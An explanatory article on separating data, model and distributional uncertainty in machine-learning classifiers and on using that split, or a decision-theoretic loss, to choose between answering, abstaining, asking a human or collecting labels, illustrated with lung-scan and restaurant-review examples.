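# Data Uncertainty and Distributional Uncertainty in the Choice to Abstain, Ask a Human or Collect Data

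## Kinds of uncertainty and the choices they inform

A machine-learning classifier takes in the features of a case, such as the pixels of an image, and returns a probability for each possible outcome. Often no outcome gets a probability near one. The outcome may be noisy, so that even a perfect model could not predict it with certainty. Or the model may have too little data, either because examples were scarce or because the case resembles none of them. Researchers have long distinguished these kinds of uncertainty in the hope of learning when to let the system answer, have it abstain, hand the case to a person or collect more data. They still disagree about how much the source of the uncertainty should determine that choice.

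Suppose a hospital group uses a classifier to estimate the chance that a nodule on a lung scan is malignant. Its developers trained it on scans from three hospitals that all use the same make of scanner. A new scan from one of these hospitals shows a medium-sized nodule with a slightly ragged edge. The archive holds hundreds that look the same, and half of them proved malignant. The classifier returns 0.5, which is correct because nothing in the image distinguishes the malignant nodules from the benign ones. This is data uncertainty, the uncertainty about an outcome that would remain even if we knew its true probability given the observed features. Collecting another hundred thousand scans of the same kind would confirm the figure but would not help the radiologist determine whether this patient's nodule is malignant.

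In the afternoon a scan comes in from a clinic with an unfamiliar machine, whose images have a different contrast and grain. The classifier might return 0.5 again, or 0.97, but nobody has checked either figure on images like these. Distributional uncertainty arises when an input is unlike the training data. An input drawn from a different source than the training data is called out-of-distribution. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, describe data uncertainty as a "known-unknown" and distributional uncertainty as an "unknown-unknown".

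Model uncertainty is uncertainty about the model's parameters that arises because the training data are finite. It can be large even when no unfamiliar machine is involved. If the three hospitals have seen a rare type of nodule only four times, that is too few cases to estimate precisely how often the type is malignant, but a few hundred more from the same hospitals would be enough. Total uncertainty is the uncertainty in the final prediction, whatever its source.

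The same phrase can mean different things in different papers. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, call doubt about parameters "approximation uncertainty" and reserve "model uncertainty" for doubt about whether the designer chose the right family of models.

### Aleatoric and epistemic

Most of the literature distinguishes only two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is data uncertainty, and epistemic uncertainty is all the uncertainty that more knowledge could remove. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of each. Even the best possible model of a coin toss gives only probabilities for heads and tails. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether *kichwa* means "head" or "tail", but can look it up.

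Few dispute that model uncertainty is epistemic, but distributional uncertainty is harder to classify. The Bayesian tradition represents what a learner has and has not learned as a probability distribution over models. It treats distributional uncertainty as part of model uncertainty, because models that fit the training data should disagree far from those data. Malinin and Gales treat it as a separate kind, and designed a type of network, the Prior Network, to represent it. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) keeps data and model uncertainty as the two basic kinds and notes that some approaches add distributional uncertainty.

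Distributional uncertainty could arguably even be called aleatoric. Williams's blog post *Distributional Uncertainty* gives the example of a network with three output classes. The network will misclassify every picture of a fourth class, no matter how large it is or how many examples of the first three classes are added, so for that network the uncertainty is irreducible. Adding an "undefined" output, with training pictures to match, makes the same uncertainty reducible. The more common practice of calling both model and distributional uncertainty "epistemic" is therefore a convention. It works well enough as long as one remembers that reducing each may require different data.

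### Where the words come from

Philosophers first used "aleatoric" and "epistemic" to distinguish two interpretations of probability, as the stable frequency of an event (aleatoric) and as a degree of belief (epistemic). *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) traces how the terms moved into risk analysis, where they came to describe parts of the uncertainty in a model, and then into machine learning.

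In the 1980s the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute each estimated the seismic hazard at reactor sites in the eastern United States. For most sites their mean estimates differed significantly, and nobody could fully explain why. In 1993 the institute and two federal agencies set up a Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which recommended a better method in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997). The committee told analysts to handle aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance, separately from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. It preferred these terms because plainer words, such as "uncertainty" alone, already had several meanings. To illustrate the difference, SSHAC imagined having thousands of years of earthquake records for a single site.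 Epistemic uncertainty would shrink almost to nothing, but the strongest shaking in the coming year would still be a matter of chance. The committee also granted that the division was "somewhat arbitrary", and that leading theorists of probability recognise only one kind of uncertainty, lack of knowledge.

The National Research Council's *Review of Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (1997) discusses those concessions. An analyst can model earthquakes as random events spread evenly over a region, or as the work of particular faults whose number and position are unknown. Both models give about the same total uncertainty and the same mean hazard, but the fault model makes far more of the uncertainty epistemic. A decision that depends on the epistemic share therefore depends on which model the analyst chose, when either would have been reasonable. The review also gives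 the example of a coin toss, where no rational person would change a bet after the coin has landed but is still covered, even though the uncertainty has gone from all aleatory to all epistemic.

The panel did find that decisions should take into account how much of the present uncertainty might be resolved during the life of the project. If later research raises the estimated hazard above the regulatory limit, the owner has to retrofit the plant at great expense, while a fall in the estimate brings only a modest gain. An owner who foresees such changes has reason to build more cautiously today. The label given to an uncertainty may hint at how much of it will be resolved, but does not establish this.

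*Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) defines uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it, and aleatory if not. Machine-learning researchers had begun to borrow the terms by the early 2010s. The terms became popular after work by Yarin Gal and Alex Kendall in 2016 and 2017, according to *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025).

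Whether uncertainty counts as data (aleatoric) uncertainty depends on a modelling choice. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of two classes that overlap when plotted on one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added. The overlap is data uncertainty for a classifier that sees only the first feature, and it vanishes for one that sees both. Adding features therefore tends to lower aleatoric uncertainty, but it also tends to raise epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs needs more data to fit. For the borderline nodule, the second feature might be a scan taken three months later, which would show whether the nodule had grown.

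### Splitting the entropy

The usual way to put numbers on the two parts starts from Shannon entropy. For an outcome that occurs with probability $p$ and otherwise does not, the entropy in bits is

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

It is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 when the odds are even. Now suppose that the training data leave a range of models plausible, each with its own parameters $\theta$ and its own weight. Developers usually approximate that range with an ensemble, a handful of networks trained from different random starting points. The system's prediction for an input $x$ is the weighted average of the models' predictions, and its entropy splits exactly:

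$$\underbrace{H(Y\mid x)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H(Y\mid x,\theta)\big]}_{\text{expected entropy}} + \underbrace{I(Y;\theta\mid x)}_{\text{mutual information}}.$$

The expected entropy represents data uncertainty. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), which credits the split to Depeweg and colleagues, explains that fixing a single model removes any uncertainty about the model, so the entropy of its prediction reflects only noise in the outcome. Since nobody knows which model is right, one averages this entropy over all of them. The mutual information represents epistemic uncertainty. It measures how much one would expect to learn about the outcome by finding out which model is right and, by symmetry, how much one would expect to learn about the model by observing the outcome. The second reading makes it useful for choosing which examples to label,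 where it is called the BALD score.

Two inputs can have the same 50/50 prediction but different kinds of uncertainty. For the first input, every plausible model gives a probability of 0.5. Each model's entropy is 1 bit, so the expected entropy equals the total of 1 bit and the mutual information is 0. For the second input, half of the plausible models give 0.9 and half give 0.1. The average is still 0.5 and the total is still 1 bit, but each model's entropy is only $h(0.9) = h(0.1) \approx 0.47$ bits. The remaining 0.53 bits are mutual information, which comes from the disagreement between the models. Finding out which half of the models is right would raise the chance of guessing the second input's outcome correctly from 50% to 90%, but the chance for the first input would stay at 50%.

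| What the plausible models give | Average | Total (bits) | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All give 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half give 0.9, half give 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Every probability from 0 to 1, equally weighted | 0.5 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

The last row is a coin about which one knows nothing. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use it to show that the averaged prediction alone cannot distinguish complete ignorance of a coin from certainty that it is fair. Complete ignorance also gets a lower epistemic score than the second row, where the data have ruled out everything except 0.9 and 0.1. This is correct if epistemic uncertainty means disagreement among plausible models, but it looks wrong if epistemic uncertainty means how many models remain plausible. Partly for that reason, *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer,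 Sale and colleagues, 2022) questions whether mutual information is the right quantity. The identity is a theorem, so the dispute is only over what its terms measure.

A large mutual information also does not mean that more data of the usual kind will help. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with an example. Inputs come in two types, and all the training data are of the first type, where labels are fair coin flips. A hidden bit, 0 or 1 with equal chance, fixes the label of every input of the second type. For such an input the total uncertainty is one bit, and all of it is mutual information, because anyone who knew the hidden bit would know the label. The training data contain no information about the hidden bit, so a million more examples of the first type would leave the uncertainty at one bit, while a single labelled example of the second type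 would remove it. Young divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would reduce and a part that only data from elsewhere would. The uncertainty about the rare nodule at the three hospitals is of the first kind. The uncertainty about scans from the clinic's unfamiliar machine is closer to the second, since another year of scans from the old machines may reduce it little and a modest batch from the new one may reduce it a great deal.

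### What a system can do when it is unsure

The distinction between data and distributional uncertainty may not matter if a system has to answer immediately. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede this point to the Bayesians who argue that a forced decision depends on the averaged probabilities. The best bet is therefore the same in all three rows of the table. The distinction may matter when the system has other options, such as abstaining, asking a human or collecting data.

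- Answering costs whatever a wrong prediction costs, and it changes nothing in what anyone knows about the case beforehand.
- Abstaining, also called selective prediction or the reject option, means declining to answer when a score passes a threshold; it exchanges the risk of an error for a known cost, such as a delayed diagnosis, and leaves the uncertainty as it was.
- Deferral hands the case to a human or another decision-maker, who then decides it; it costs a radiologist's time plus the radiologist's own mistakes, and it improves the decision where the radiologist has information or experience that the classifier lacks.
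- Asking a question, for instance whether the patient has ever smoked, costs a delay and somebody's attention, and the reply can reduce data uncertainty because it adds to the features observed.
- Measuring more features, by a second scan or a biopsy, can reduce data uncertainty much further, at a higher price in money and sometimes in harm to the patient.
- Collecting labels means establishing the true outcome for further scans and retraining the model on them; it costs expert hours and computing, and it can reduce model and distributional uncertainty, though mostly for later patients.

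When developers choose which unlabelled examples to have labelled so that the retrained model improves most, they are doing active learning.

A biopsy could settle the diagnosis of the borderline nodule, but more labels from the old machines could not. For the scan from the unfamiliar machine, a few dozen labelled images from that clinic might be more useful, and until they arrive, a radiologist who has read such images before is probably the safer judge. These pairings are only plausible defaults. A biopsy would settle the second case too, and a radiologist who sees only the same borderline image as the classifier may do no better than chance.

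The labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" become harder to apply once a system can ask questions. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, ICLR Blogposts 2025) considers a chatbot partway through a conversation. Given the text so far, some uncertainty about the right answer is aleatoric because more training could not remove it, but it is also epistemic because the chatbot could remove it by asking another question. On Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition, either label can apply, depending on whether anyone intends to keep asking questions.

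Researchers differ on how much the distinction between sources of uncertainty should guide the choice of action. Malinin and Gales hold that a system should tell the sources apart because they call for different actions. Bickford Smith and colleagues would start from the decision and its losses, and use those to derive both the measure of uncertainty and the value of new data. Kirchhof and colleagues argue that current methods cannot cleanly separate the sources, and recommend that developers choose and test uncertainty estimates for the particular task.

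## The case for telling the sources apart

Malinin and Gales's claim that different sources of uncertainty call for different actions is most persuasive when two predictions look the same. Suppose the classifier returns 0.5 both for the borderline nodule and for the scan from the unfamiliar machine. New labels would help only with the second, so a hospital that sees only the 0.5 cannot tell when they are worth buying. If it bought labels whenever a prediction was near 0.5, it could spend most of its budget on borderline nodules that would remain uncertain.

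A confident prediction can also hide the source of uncertainty. If the classifier returned 0.97 for the unfamiliar scan, no rule based on that number alone would flag it, but a separate score for unfamiliarity might.

Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, compare the two situations to a patient who consults several doctors. The doctors may all be too unsure to make a diagnosis, or they may each be confident but disagree with one another. Their average opinion could be the same in both cases, but Heiss and colleagues point out that the cases can lead to "very different decisions". A patient whose doctors are all unsure probably needs another test, while one whose doctors disagree may do better to find someone who has seen the disease before.

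In 2018 researchers had two main ways of making a network react to unfamiliar inputs, and Malinin and Gales criticized both. Training the network to return flat predictions on such inputs makes an unfamiliar scan look exactly like a borderline one. The networks in an ensemble should disagree on inputs far from the training data, but nothing guarantees that they will when they have tens of millions of parameters. Malinin and Gales therefore proposed the Prior Network, a single network trained to output directly the spread of predictions that a well-behaved ensemble would produce.

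### Prior Networks

Let $\mu$ be the list of true class probabilities for an input $x$, let $\theta$ be the network's parameters and let $\mathcal{D}$ be the training data. Malinin and Gales write the prediction as

$$P(y\mid x,\mathcal{D})=\iint \underbrace{p(y\mid\mu)}_{\text{data}}\;\underbrace{p(\mu\mid x,\theta)}_{\text{distributional}}\;\underbrace{p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})}_{\text{model}}\;d\mu\,d\theta.$$

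The right-hand term covers the range of parameters that the training data leave plausible. The middle term is new. Given its parameters and an input, the network returns a distribution over the class probabilities instead of a single set of them. The left-hand term is the randomness in the label that remains once those probabilities are fixed. Integrating over $\mu$ gives the ordinary prediction but discards the width of the middle distribution. That width would distinguish the borderline nodule from the unfamiliar scan.

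For the middle term they chose the Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter $\alpha_c$ for each class:

$$\mathrm{Dir}(\mu\mid\alpha)\propto\prod_c \mu_c^{\alpha_c-1},\qquad \alpha_0=\sum_c\alpha_c,\qquad P(y=c\mid x)=\frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0}.$$

The ratios between the parameters determine the prediction, and their sum $\alpha_0$, the precision, determines how tightly the distribution clusters around it. The outputs of an ordinary classifier can be read in a similar way. If $\alpha_c$ is the exponential of the network's output for class $c$, then $\alpha_c/\alpha_0$ is the usual softmax probability. Adding the same constant to every output multiplies every $\alpha_c$ by the same factor, which changes the precision but not the prediction. The ordinary training loss depends only on the prediction, so it leaves the precision undetermined.

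To set the precision, Malinin and Gales trained the network on familiar and unfamiliar inputs together. For each familiar input, the target was a sharp Dirichlet concentrated on the correct class, with a precision of 1,000 for handwritten digits and 100 for small photographs. For each unfamiliar input, the target was a flat Dirichlet, with every parameter equal to 1, which makes all combinations of class probabilities equally plausible. The loss was the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between these targets and the network's output, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. For a familiar input where classes overlap, they wanted a sharp distribution centred on equal class probabilities, which represents confidence that the outcome is unpredictable.

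### Two predictions of 50/50

With two classes, malignant and benign, Dir(50,50) represents the borderline nodule and Dir(1,1) represents the unfamiliar scan. Both give a 0.5 probability of malignancy. Updating Dir(1,1) by Bayes' rule on 98 similar scans, 49 of them malignant, gives Dir(50,50).

The mutual information between the outcome and $\mu$ measures how much one label would be expected to tell us about the true probability. For a Dirichlet with two equal whole-number parameters $a$, the general formula reduces to

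$$I=\ln 2-\left(\frac{1}{a+1}+\frac{1}{a+2}+\dots+\frac{1}{2a}\right).$$

For $a=50$ the bracket is about 0.688, which leaves 0.005 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms). For $a=1$ the bracket is 0.5, which leaves 0.193 nats, or 0.28 bits, the value given earlier for the coin we know nothing about.

| | Dir(50,50) | Dir(1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of malignancy | 0.5 | 0.5 |
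| Central 95% of plausible values | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.025 to 0.975 |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.005 | 0.193 |
| Differential entropy (nats) | −1.58 | 0 |
| Prediction after one more scan proves malignant | 0.505 | 0.667 |

Differential entropy measures how spread out the distribution over $\mu$ is. It can be negative, and it is highest when the distribution is flat. The last row shows that one labelled scan barely moves the estimate for the borderline nodule but moves the estimate for the unfamiliar machine by a sixth. If labels cost money, the second row of numbers that a Prior Network supplies is worth having, provided the network assigns the right Dirichlet to each scan.

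### Overlapping classes and noisy digits

Malinin and Gales first tried the method on points in a plane, drawn from three equidistant Gaussian clusters. When the clusters were narrow, the entropy of the prediction and the differential entropy were both low near the data and high elsewhere, so either one showed which points were unfamiliar. When the clusters were four times as wide and overlapped, the entropy of the prediction was high in the overlap as well as far from the data, so it no longer showed which points were unfamiliar. The differential entropy stayed low over the whole region of training data and high outside it.

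They then trained networks on the handwritten digits of MNIST and mixed the test digits with handwritten letters from Omniglot, which covers many alphabets. The task was to pick out the Omniglot characters by their uncertainty scores. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), given here in per cent. It is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 50 is guesswork and 100 is perfect.

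A standard network using plain entropy already scored 98.8 on clean images, which left almost no room for improvement. Malinin and Gales attribute this to the dataset, because clean digits are rarely ambiguous and so nearly all high entropy comes from unfamiliar images. To create data uncertainty, they added heavy noise during training and testing, with a standard deviation of 3 on pixel values from −1 to 1.

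| Network and score | AUROC, clean | AUROC, noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network, entropy | 98.8 | 58.4 |
| Dropout ensemble, mutual information | 99.3 | 79.1 |
| Prior Network, entropy | 100.0 | 51.8 |
| Prior Network, mutual information | 99.5 | 22.3 |
| Prior Network, differential entropy | 100.0 | 99.8 |

The dropout ensemble comes from running one network many times with random parts switched off. Entropy's performance fell close to chance for both the ensemble and the Prior Network, while the performance of the Prior Network's differential entropy barely changed. This result is the 2018 paper's best experimental support for keeping a separate score for distributional uncertainty.

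The probability of the predicted class did best at a different task, finding the familiar digits that the network had misclassified, with an AUROC of 99.0 against 92.9 for differential entropy. A system that has to detect both its likely errors and unfamiliar inputs may need both scores.

The 22.3 for mutual information is far below 50, which means that the noisy digits usually got higher scores than the unfamiliar characters, although mutual information was supposed to measure unfamiliarity. Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, found a flaw in the original loss that probably explains this. Training data contain only class labels, so among similar borderline nodules, half have a target near "certainly malignant", half have one near "certainly benign", and none has one in the centre. The original loss heavily penalises a network for putting little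 weight where a target has a lot, so the network does best by spreading its weight towards both ends.

In the notation of the 2019 paper, two classes with a typical setting have the targets Dir(101,1) and Dir(1,101). If half of the lookalikes are malignant, the Dirichlet that minimises the original loss has both parameters near 0.21. Its mutual information is about 0.46 nats, more than twice that of the flat Dirichlet for unfamiliar scans, so a hospital that used this score to choose which scans to label would start with the borderline nodules. Its differential entropy is about −1.9, still below the flat Dirichlet's 0, which would explain why that score kept working. The 99.8 therefore shows that the network reacted differently to noisy digits and unfamiliar characters, but not that it treated the noisy digits as known toss-ups.

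Swapping the two distributions inside the KL divergence fixed the problem. For the same borderline nodule, the best answer becomes Dir(51,51), with a mutual information of about 0.005 nats. On overlapping Gaussian clusters, the old loss made mutual information higher along the class boundaries than outside the data, and the new loss corrected this. It also improved classification accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Prior Networks misclassified 14.7% of images with the old loss alone and 7.5% with the new one, compared with 8.0% for a standard network.

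### What the experiments left open

The 2018 experiments test whether a score can detect unfamiliar inputs or errors. They don't include a system that abstains at a penalty, consults a person, or collects data and retrains. Malinin and Gales give only one example of an action, collecting training data from the unfamiliar source, and they argue for it without testing it.

Training also requires samples of unfamiliar inputs, which by definition nobody has. For the digits, Malinin and Gales generated artificial images just outside the range of the real ones. For CIFAR-10, they used CIFAR-100, a similar collection of other objects. A hospital would have to guess how future machines might differ from its own, and a network that has learned to flag one kind of strange image may miss another. Malinin and Gales's results on other image collections suggest that some of this learning carries over,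 but a new contrast setting on a scanner is a subtler change than a new alphabet and may be harder to detect.

It is also unclear what should count as unfamiliar. A referee who reviewed Malinin and Gales's paper for NIPS noted that in speech recognition a new language, a new word or a new kind of background noise might all qualify, depending on the application. In one of the paper's tests, the Prior Network picked out digits from another collection, SEMEION, with an AUROC of 99.7. These images differ from MNIST mainly in having no margin around the digit. Detecting them is a success by the paper's measure, but a classifier might still read many of these digits correctly, and whether to abstain on them depends on how often it does.

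Another referee objected that the three layers become two in practice. Malinin and Gales keep the calculation manageable by using a single best set of parameters, which removes the term for model uncertainty. The rare nodule that the three hospitals have seen four times then doesn't clearly fit either remaining layer. Because it is familiar, training pushes the network towards a sharp distribution, even though four cases are too few to justify one.

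Ensembles provide some evidence that the two kinds of score respond to data as their names suggest. Heiss and colleagues compared ensembles of language models trained on 10% or all of each of six text-classification datasets. With ensembles of up to 50 models, the epistemic score fell on all six datasets as the data grew, while the aleatoric score showed no consistent trend. These are averages over whole datasets, though, and choosing what to label requires knowing which inputs will benefit. Heiss and colleagues say more research is needed before such scores can guide data collection.

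Their main result gives another reason to separate the sources, which applies even to a system that only answers. Developers usually correct an ensemble's confidence with one setting, which raises or lowers the confidence of every prediction. If the ensemble is too confident far from its training data and not confident enough near them, no single value fixes both problems. JUCAL has one setting for the members' confidence and another for the disagreement between them. It improved the log-likelihood score, which rewards putting high probability on the true class, by up to 15% over the best standard calibration. Here, separating the sources improves the final probabilities and therefore any decision based on them.

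### A policy with four actions

Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026) turn the argument into a full policy in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*. Their system, CREDENCE, is a concept bottleneck model, which first estimates a few attributes that people can understand and then derives its answer from them. For restaurant reviews, the attributes are food quality, service, ambiance and noise level, and the answer is whether the review is positive, neutral or negative. "Credal" means that the model uses a range of probabilities for each attribute instead of a single number.

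Five small networks estimate each attribute, and the variance between their estimates is the epistemic score. The aleatoric score comes from a separate output trained to predict when human annotators could not determine an attribute, which happened in 52.2% of the annotations. Using different parts of the model for the two scores is meant to stop them from rising and falling together. The policy splits the reviews at the median of each score.

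| Action | Epistemic score | Aleatoric score | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Low | Low | "The service was fantastic and the food was very good." | 78.8% |
| Collect data | High | Low | "Lobster Mac & Cheese is incredible. Service was terrible." | 56.6% |
| Human review | Low | High | "Disappointing." | 85.7% |
| Abstain | High | High | "Been there many times." | 65.3% |

The aleatoric and epistemic scores measure different things. With one of the language models that Mukherjee and colleagues tested, the aleatoric score had a rank correlation of 0.785 with how often annotators answered "unknown", compared with 0.356 for the best competing method. The epistemic score had a correlation of 0.287 with the model's errors, which is better than the competing methods but still modest, as Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge.

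The assigned actions are harder to defend, because the policy sends humans the reviews that the model gets right most often. The four groups' accuracies average 71.6%, which is the model's overall accuracy, so we can treat the groups as equal in size. Out of 100 reviews, a human would check 25 and could correct at most 3 or 4 errors, compared with up to 11 in the group marked for data collection. Mukherjee and colleagues reply that the policy uses human review because reasonable people may disagree about an ambiguous text, even when the model matches the majority. That can be a good reason, for instance when a moderator must decide whether a post is abusive and someone must be accountable for the decision. But it concerns legitimacy rather than accuracy, and a single reviewer adds only one more opinion to the disagreement.

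The high accuracy also has a simpler explanation: a short review can make the customer's opinion clear without describing the restaurant. Reviews with high aleatoric scores averaged 4.2 words, compared with 12.1 for the others. The review "Disappointing." doesn't mention the food, service, ambiance or noise, so annotators mark those attributes as unknown, but the customer was clearly unhappy. The aleatoric score measures ambiguity about the attributes, whereas the decision depends on uncertainty about the answer.

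Unlike the other three actions, collecting data does nothing for the review at hand. Someone still has to classify the review from the customer who loved the lobster and hated the service. Mukherjee and colleagues observe that a human would easily label such clear cases correctly, which is a reason to send them to a human now and use the labels for training later. The paper doesn't test whether more data would help, since no experiment collects examples like these and retrains the model. Mukherjee and colleagues also attribute some of the errors in this group to wrong labels and to annotation guidelines that conflict with what the model has learned, and more data of the same quality might not remove those errors.

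If the model's answer stands while more data are collected, the policy also accepts answers that are right 56.6% of the time and declines answers that are right 65.3% of the time. However harmful errors are, that alone can't justify this policy, because the less accurate answers should be withheld first. Because the thresholds are medians, half of the reviews fall above the threshold on each score however good the model is, so at least half are always assigned an action other than "trust". Of the trusted answers, 21.2% are wrong, which may be acceptable for restaurant reviews but not for lung scans.

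Another experiment shows a clearer use for the aleatoric score. Mukherjee and colleagues replaced some of the model's attribute estimates with the correct values. Accuracy rose by an average of 18.9 percentage points when they corrected the attributes with the highest aleatoric scores, and by 4.3 points when they corrected those with the highest epistemic scores. (They describe correcting the top five attributes, but the restaurant data have only four, so the exact procedure there is unclear.) The result suggests that a person who can supply a missing fact about an ambiguous case is very useful. For a review that says only "Disappointing.", that person would be the customer, who knows how the food was, rather than someone who can only reread the review.

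None of these tests includes text from an unfamiliar source. The epistemic score reflects disagreement on reviews from the same collection as the training data, so it is closer to model uncertainty than to distributional uncertainty. The policy's recommendation for the scan from the unfamiliar machine is therefore untested.

Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team, applied the same four actions to question answering in *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models*. They train the epistemic score to predict errors and the aleatoric score to predict how ambiguous a question is. Their example for data collection is "What is the capital of Burundi?", which has a clear answer that the model may not know. Their example for human review is "Who is the US president?", where the answer depends on the date. As with the restaurant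 reviews, accuracy was highest in the group for human review, at 83%, followed by trust, at 76%. The other two groups were in the reverse order, with data collection at 66% and abstention at 60%.

Mukherjee and colleagues compared their model with semantic entropy, a standard method that measures how much a model's possible answers differ in meaning. Semantic entropy's two scores rose and fell together, so 79% of the 500 questions were assigned to "trust" or "abstain" and few to the other two actions. The researchers see this as a failure to support routing. Their own model spread the questions almost evenly over the four actions. They also caution that separating the scores by design does not guarantee that each measures what its name suggests, and other researchers have taken this doubt much further.

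An even spread is not a benefit in itself. For a system that has to choose which answers to give without help, the standard method did better. It put 198 questions in the "trust" group and got 78% of them right, while the new model put 119 there and got 76% right. The new model marked more questions for data collection or human review, which would justify separating the sources if those actions improved the answers enough to cover their cost. The experiment sorted the questions but did not carry out those actions.

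## The case for starting from the decision

Mukherjee and colleagues choose an action based on the source of the uncertainty, without comparing the loss from each action. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues start instead from the decision and the loss that each possible mistake would cause.

The idea existed before machine learning researchers took an interest in it. Bickford Smith and colleagues build on statistical work by DeGroot from 1962 and Dawid from 1998. *On the Role of Decision Theory in Uncertainty Analysis* (2010) recommends focusing on the decision behind an analysis to avoid confusing aleatory with epistemic uncertainty, although it holds that analysts can still distinguish the two.

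### Uncertainty as expected loss

Let $z$ be the unknown outcome, $p(z)$ the system's beliefs about it, and $\ell(a,z)$ the loss from taking action $a$ when the outcome is $z$. The best action is the one with the lowest average loss under those beliefs. Bickford Smith and colleagues define uncertainty as the average loss that remains when the system takes it:

$$h[p]=\min_a\;\mathbb{E}_{p(z)}[\ell(a,z)].$$

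Two familiar measures follow from this definition. Suppose a radiologist has to predict how wide a nodule will be in three months, and the loss is the squared error. If $m$ is the mean of the radiologist's beliefs, then

$$\mathbb{E}[(a-z)^2]=(a-m)^2+\mathrm{Var}(z).$$

The best prediction is $a=m$, which removes the first term and leaves the variance. The variance is therefore the measure of uncertainty under squared loss.

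Now suppose that the action is to report a whole probability distribution $a$, and that the loss is $-\log a(z)$, which is large when the actual outcome had a low reported probability. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log a(z)]=H[p]+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,a).$$

The KL divergence is zero only when $a=p$, so the best action is to report one's actual beliefs. The remaining loss is the Shannon entropy of those beliefs. Someone who has specified the loss therefore doesn't need to choose separately between variance and entropy.

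Neither may suit the hospital. Suppose that leaving a malignant nodule untreated has a loss of 10, operating on a benign one has a loss of 1, and correct decisions have no loss. If the chance of malignancy is $p$, the expected loss is $10p$ for leaving the nodule alone and $1-p$ for operating. The uncertainty is the smaller of these two expected losses. For a patient with a 50% chance of cancer it is 0.5, because the surgeon operates and is wrong half the time. For a patient with a 9% chance it is 0.9, because leaving the nodule alone has an expected loss of 0.9 and operating has one of 0.91. Entropy ranks these patients the other way round, at 1 bit and 0.44 bits, so a hospital that used it to decide which case to review first would wrongly start with the patient who has a 50% chance of cancer.

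### What information is worth

Let $p_n$ be the system's beliefs after $n$ training examples and $p_{n+m}$ its beliefs after $m$ more. Bickford Smith and colleagues define the expected uncertainty reduction as

$$\mathrm{EUR}(\pi,m)=h[p_n(z)]-\mathbb{E}\big[h[p_{n+m}(z)]\big],$$

where the average runs over the data that a collection policy $\pi$ might produce. As $m$ grows without limit, this becomes the reducible part of the uncertainty, and whatever remains is irreducible.

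Both parts depend on the loss, the learning method and the policy. Young's example of the hidden bit showed that one policy may remove none of the uncertainty that another would remove at once.

Data are also only one of the things a developer can change. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, trained classifiers on an artificial task where the true boundary between two classes is curved. A logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary, stayed more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted however much data it received. Neural networks with one or two hidden units had the same problem even with 20,000 examples, while wider networks did not. Anyone who tested whether the uncertainty was reducible only by adding data would have mistaken the excess uncertainty for noise in the outcome.

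Because infinite data is unavailable in practice, Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend estimating the reduction for a realistic number of new examples. The developer must simulate the new labels with the current model and approximate how the model would learn from them, and both steps can introduce errors. If the learning is exactly Bayesian, the estimate equals the expected value of sample information, a term decision theorists have used since Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961.

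The value of information is how much it would lower the expected loss of the best action. It is worth buying when that reduction exceeds its price. Information that could not change the action has no value for the decision, however much it would reduce the model's uncertainty.

### A cost table

Suppose that a wrong answer has a loss of 1, abstaining has a loss of 0.3, and asking a person has a loss of 0.1 plus the chance that the person is wrong. The system's averaged prediction for each of two scans is a 50% chance of malignancy. Every plausible model gives 0.5 for the first scan, the borderline nodule, while half of the models give 0.9 for the second and half give 0.1.

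| Action | Every model gives 0.5 | Half give 0.9, half give 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Abstain | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Ask someone with the same information | 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 | 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 |
| Ask someone who knows which model is right | 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Ask someone with an earlier scan, who errs 5% of the time | 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15 | 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15 |

If the system can only answer or abstain, the disagreement between the models changes nothing. It should abstain on both scans, at a cost of 0.3 each. (Some researchers would make abstention depend on the reducible part of the risk alone, which amounts to adopting a different loss.)

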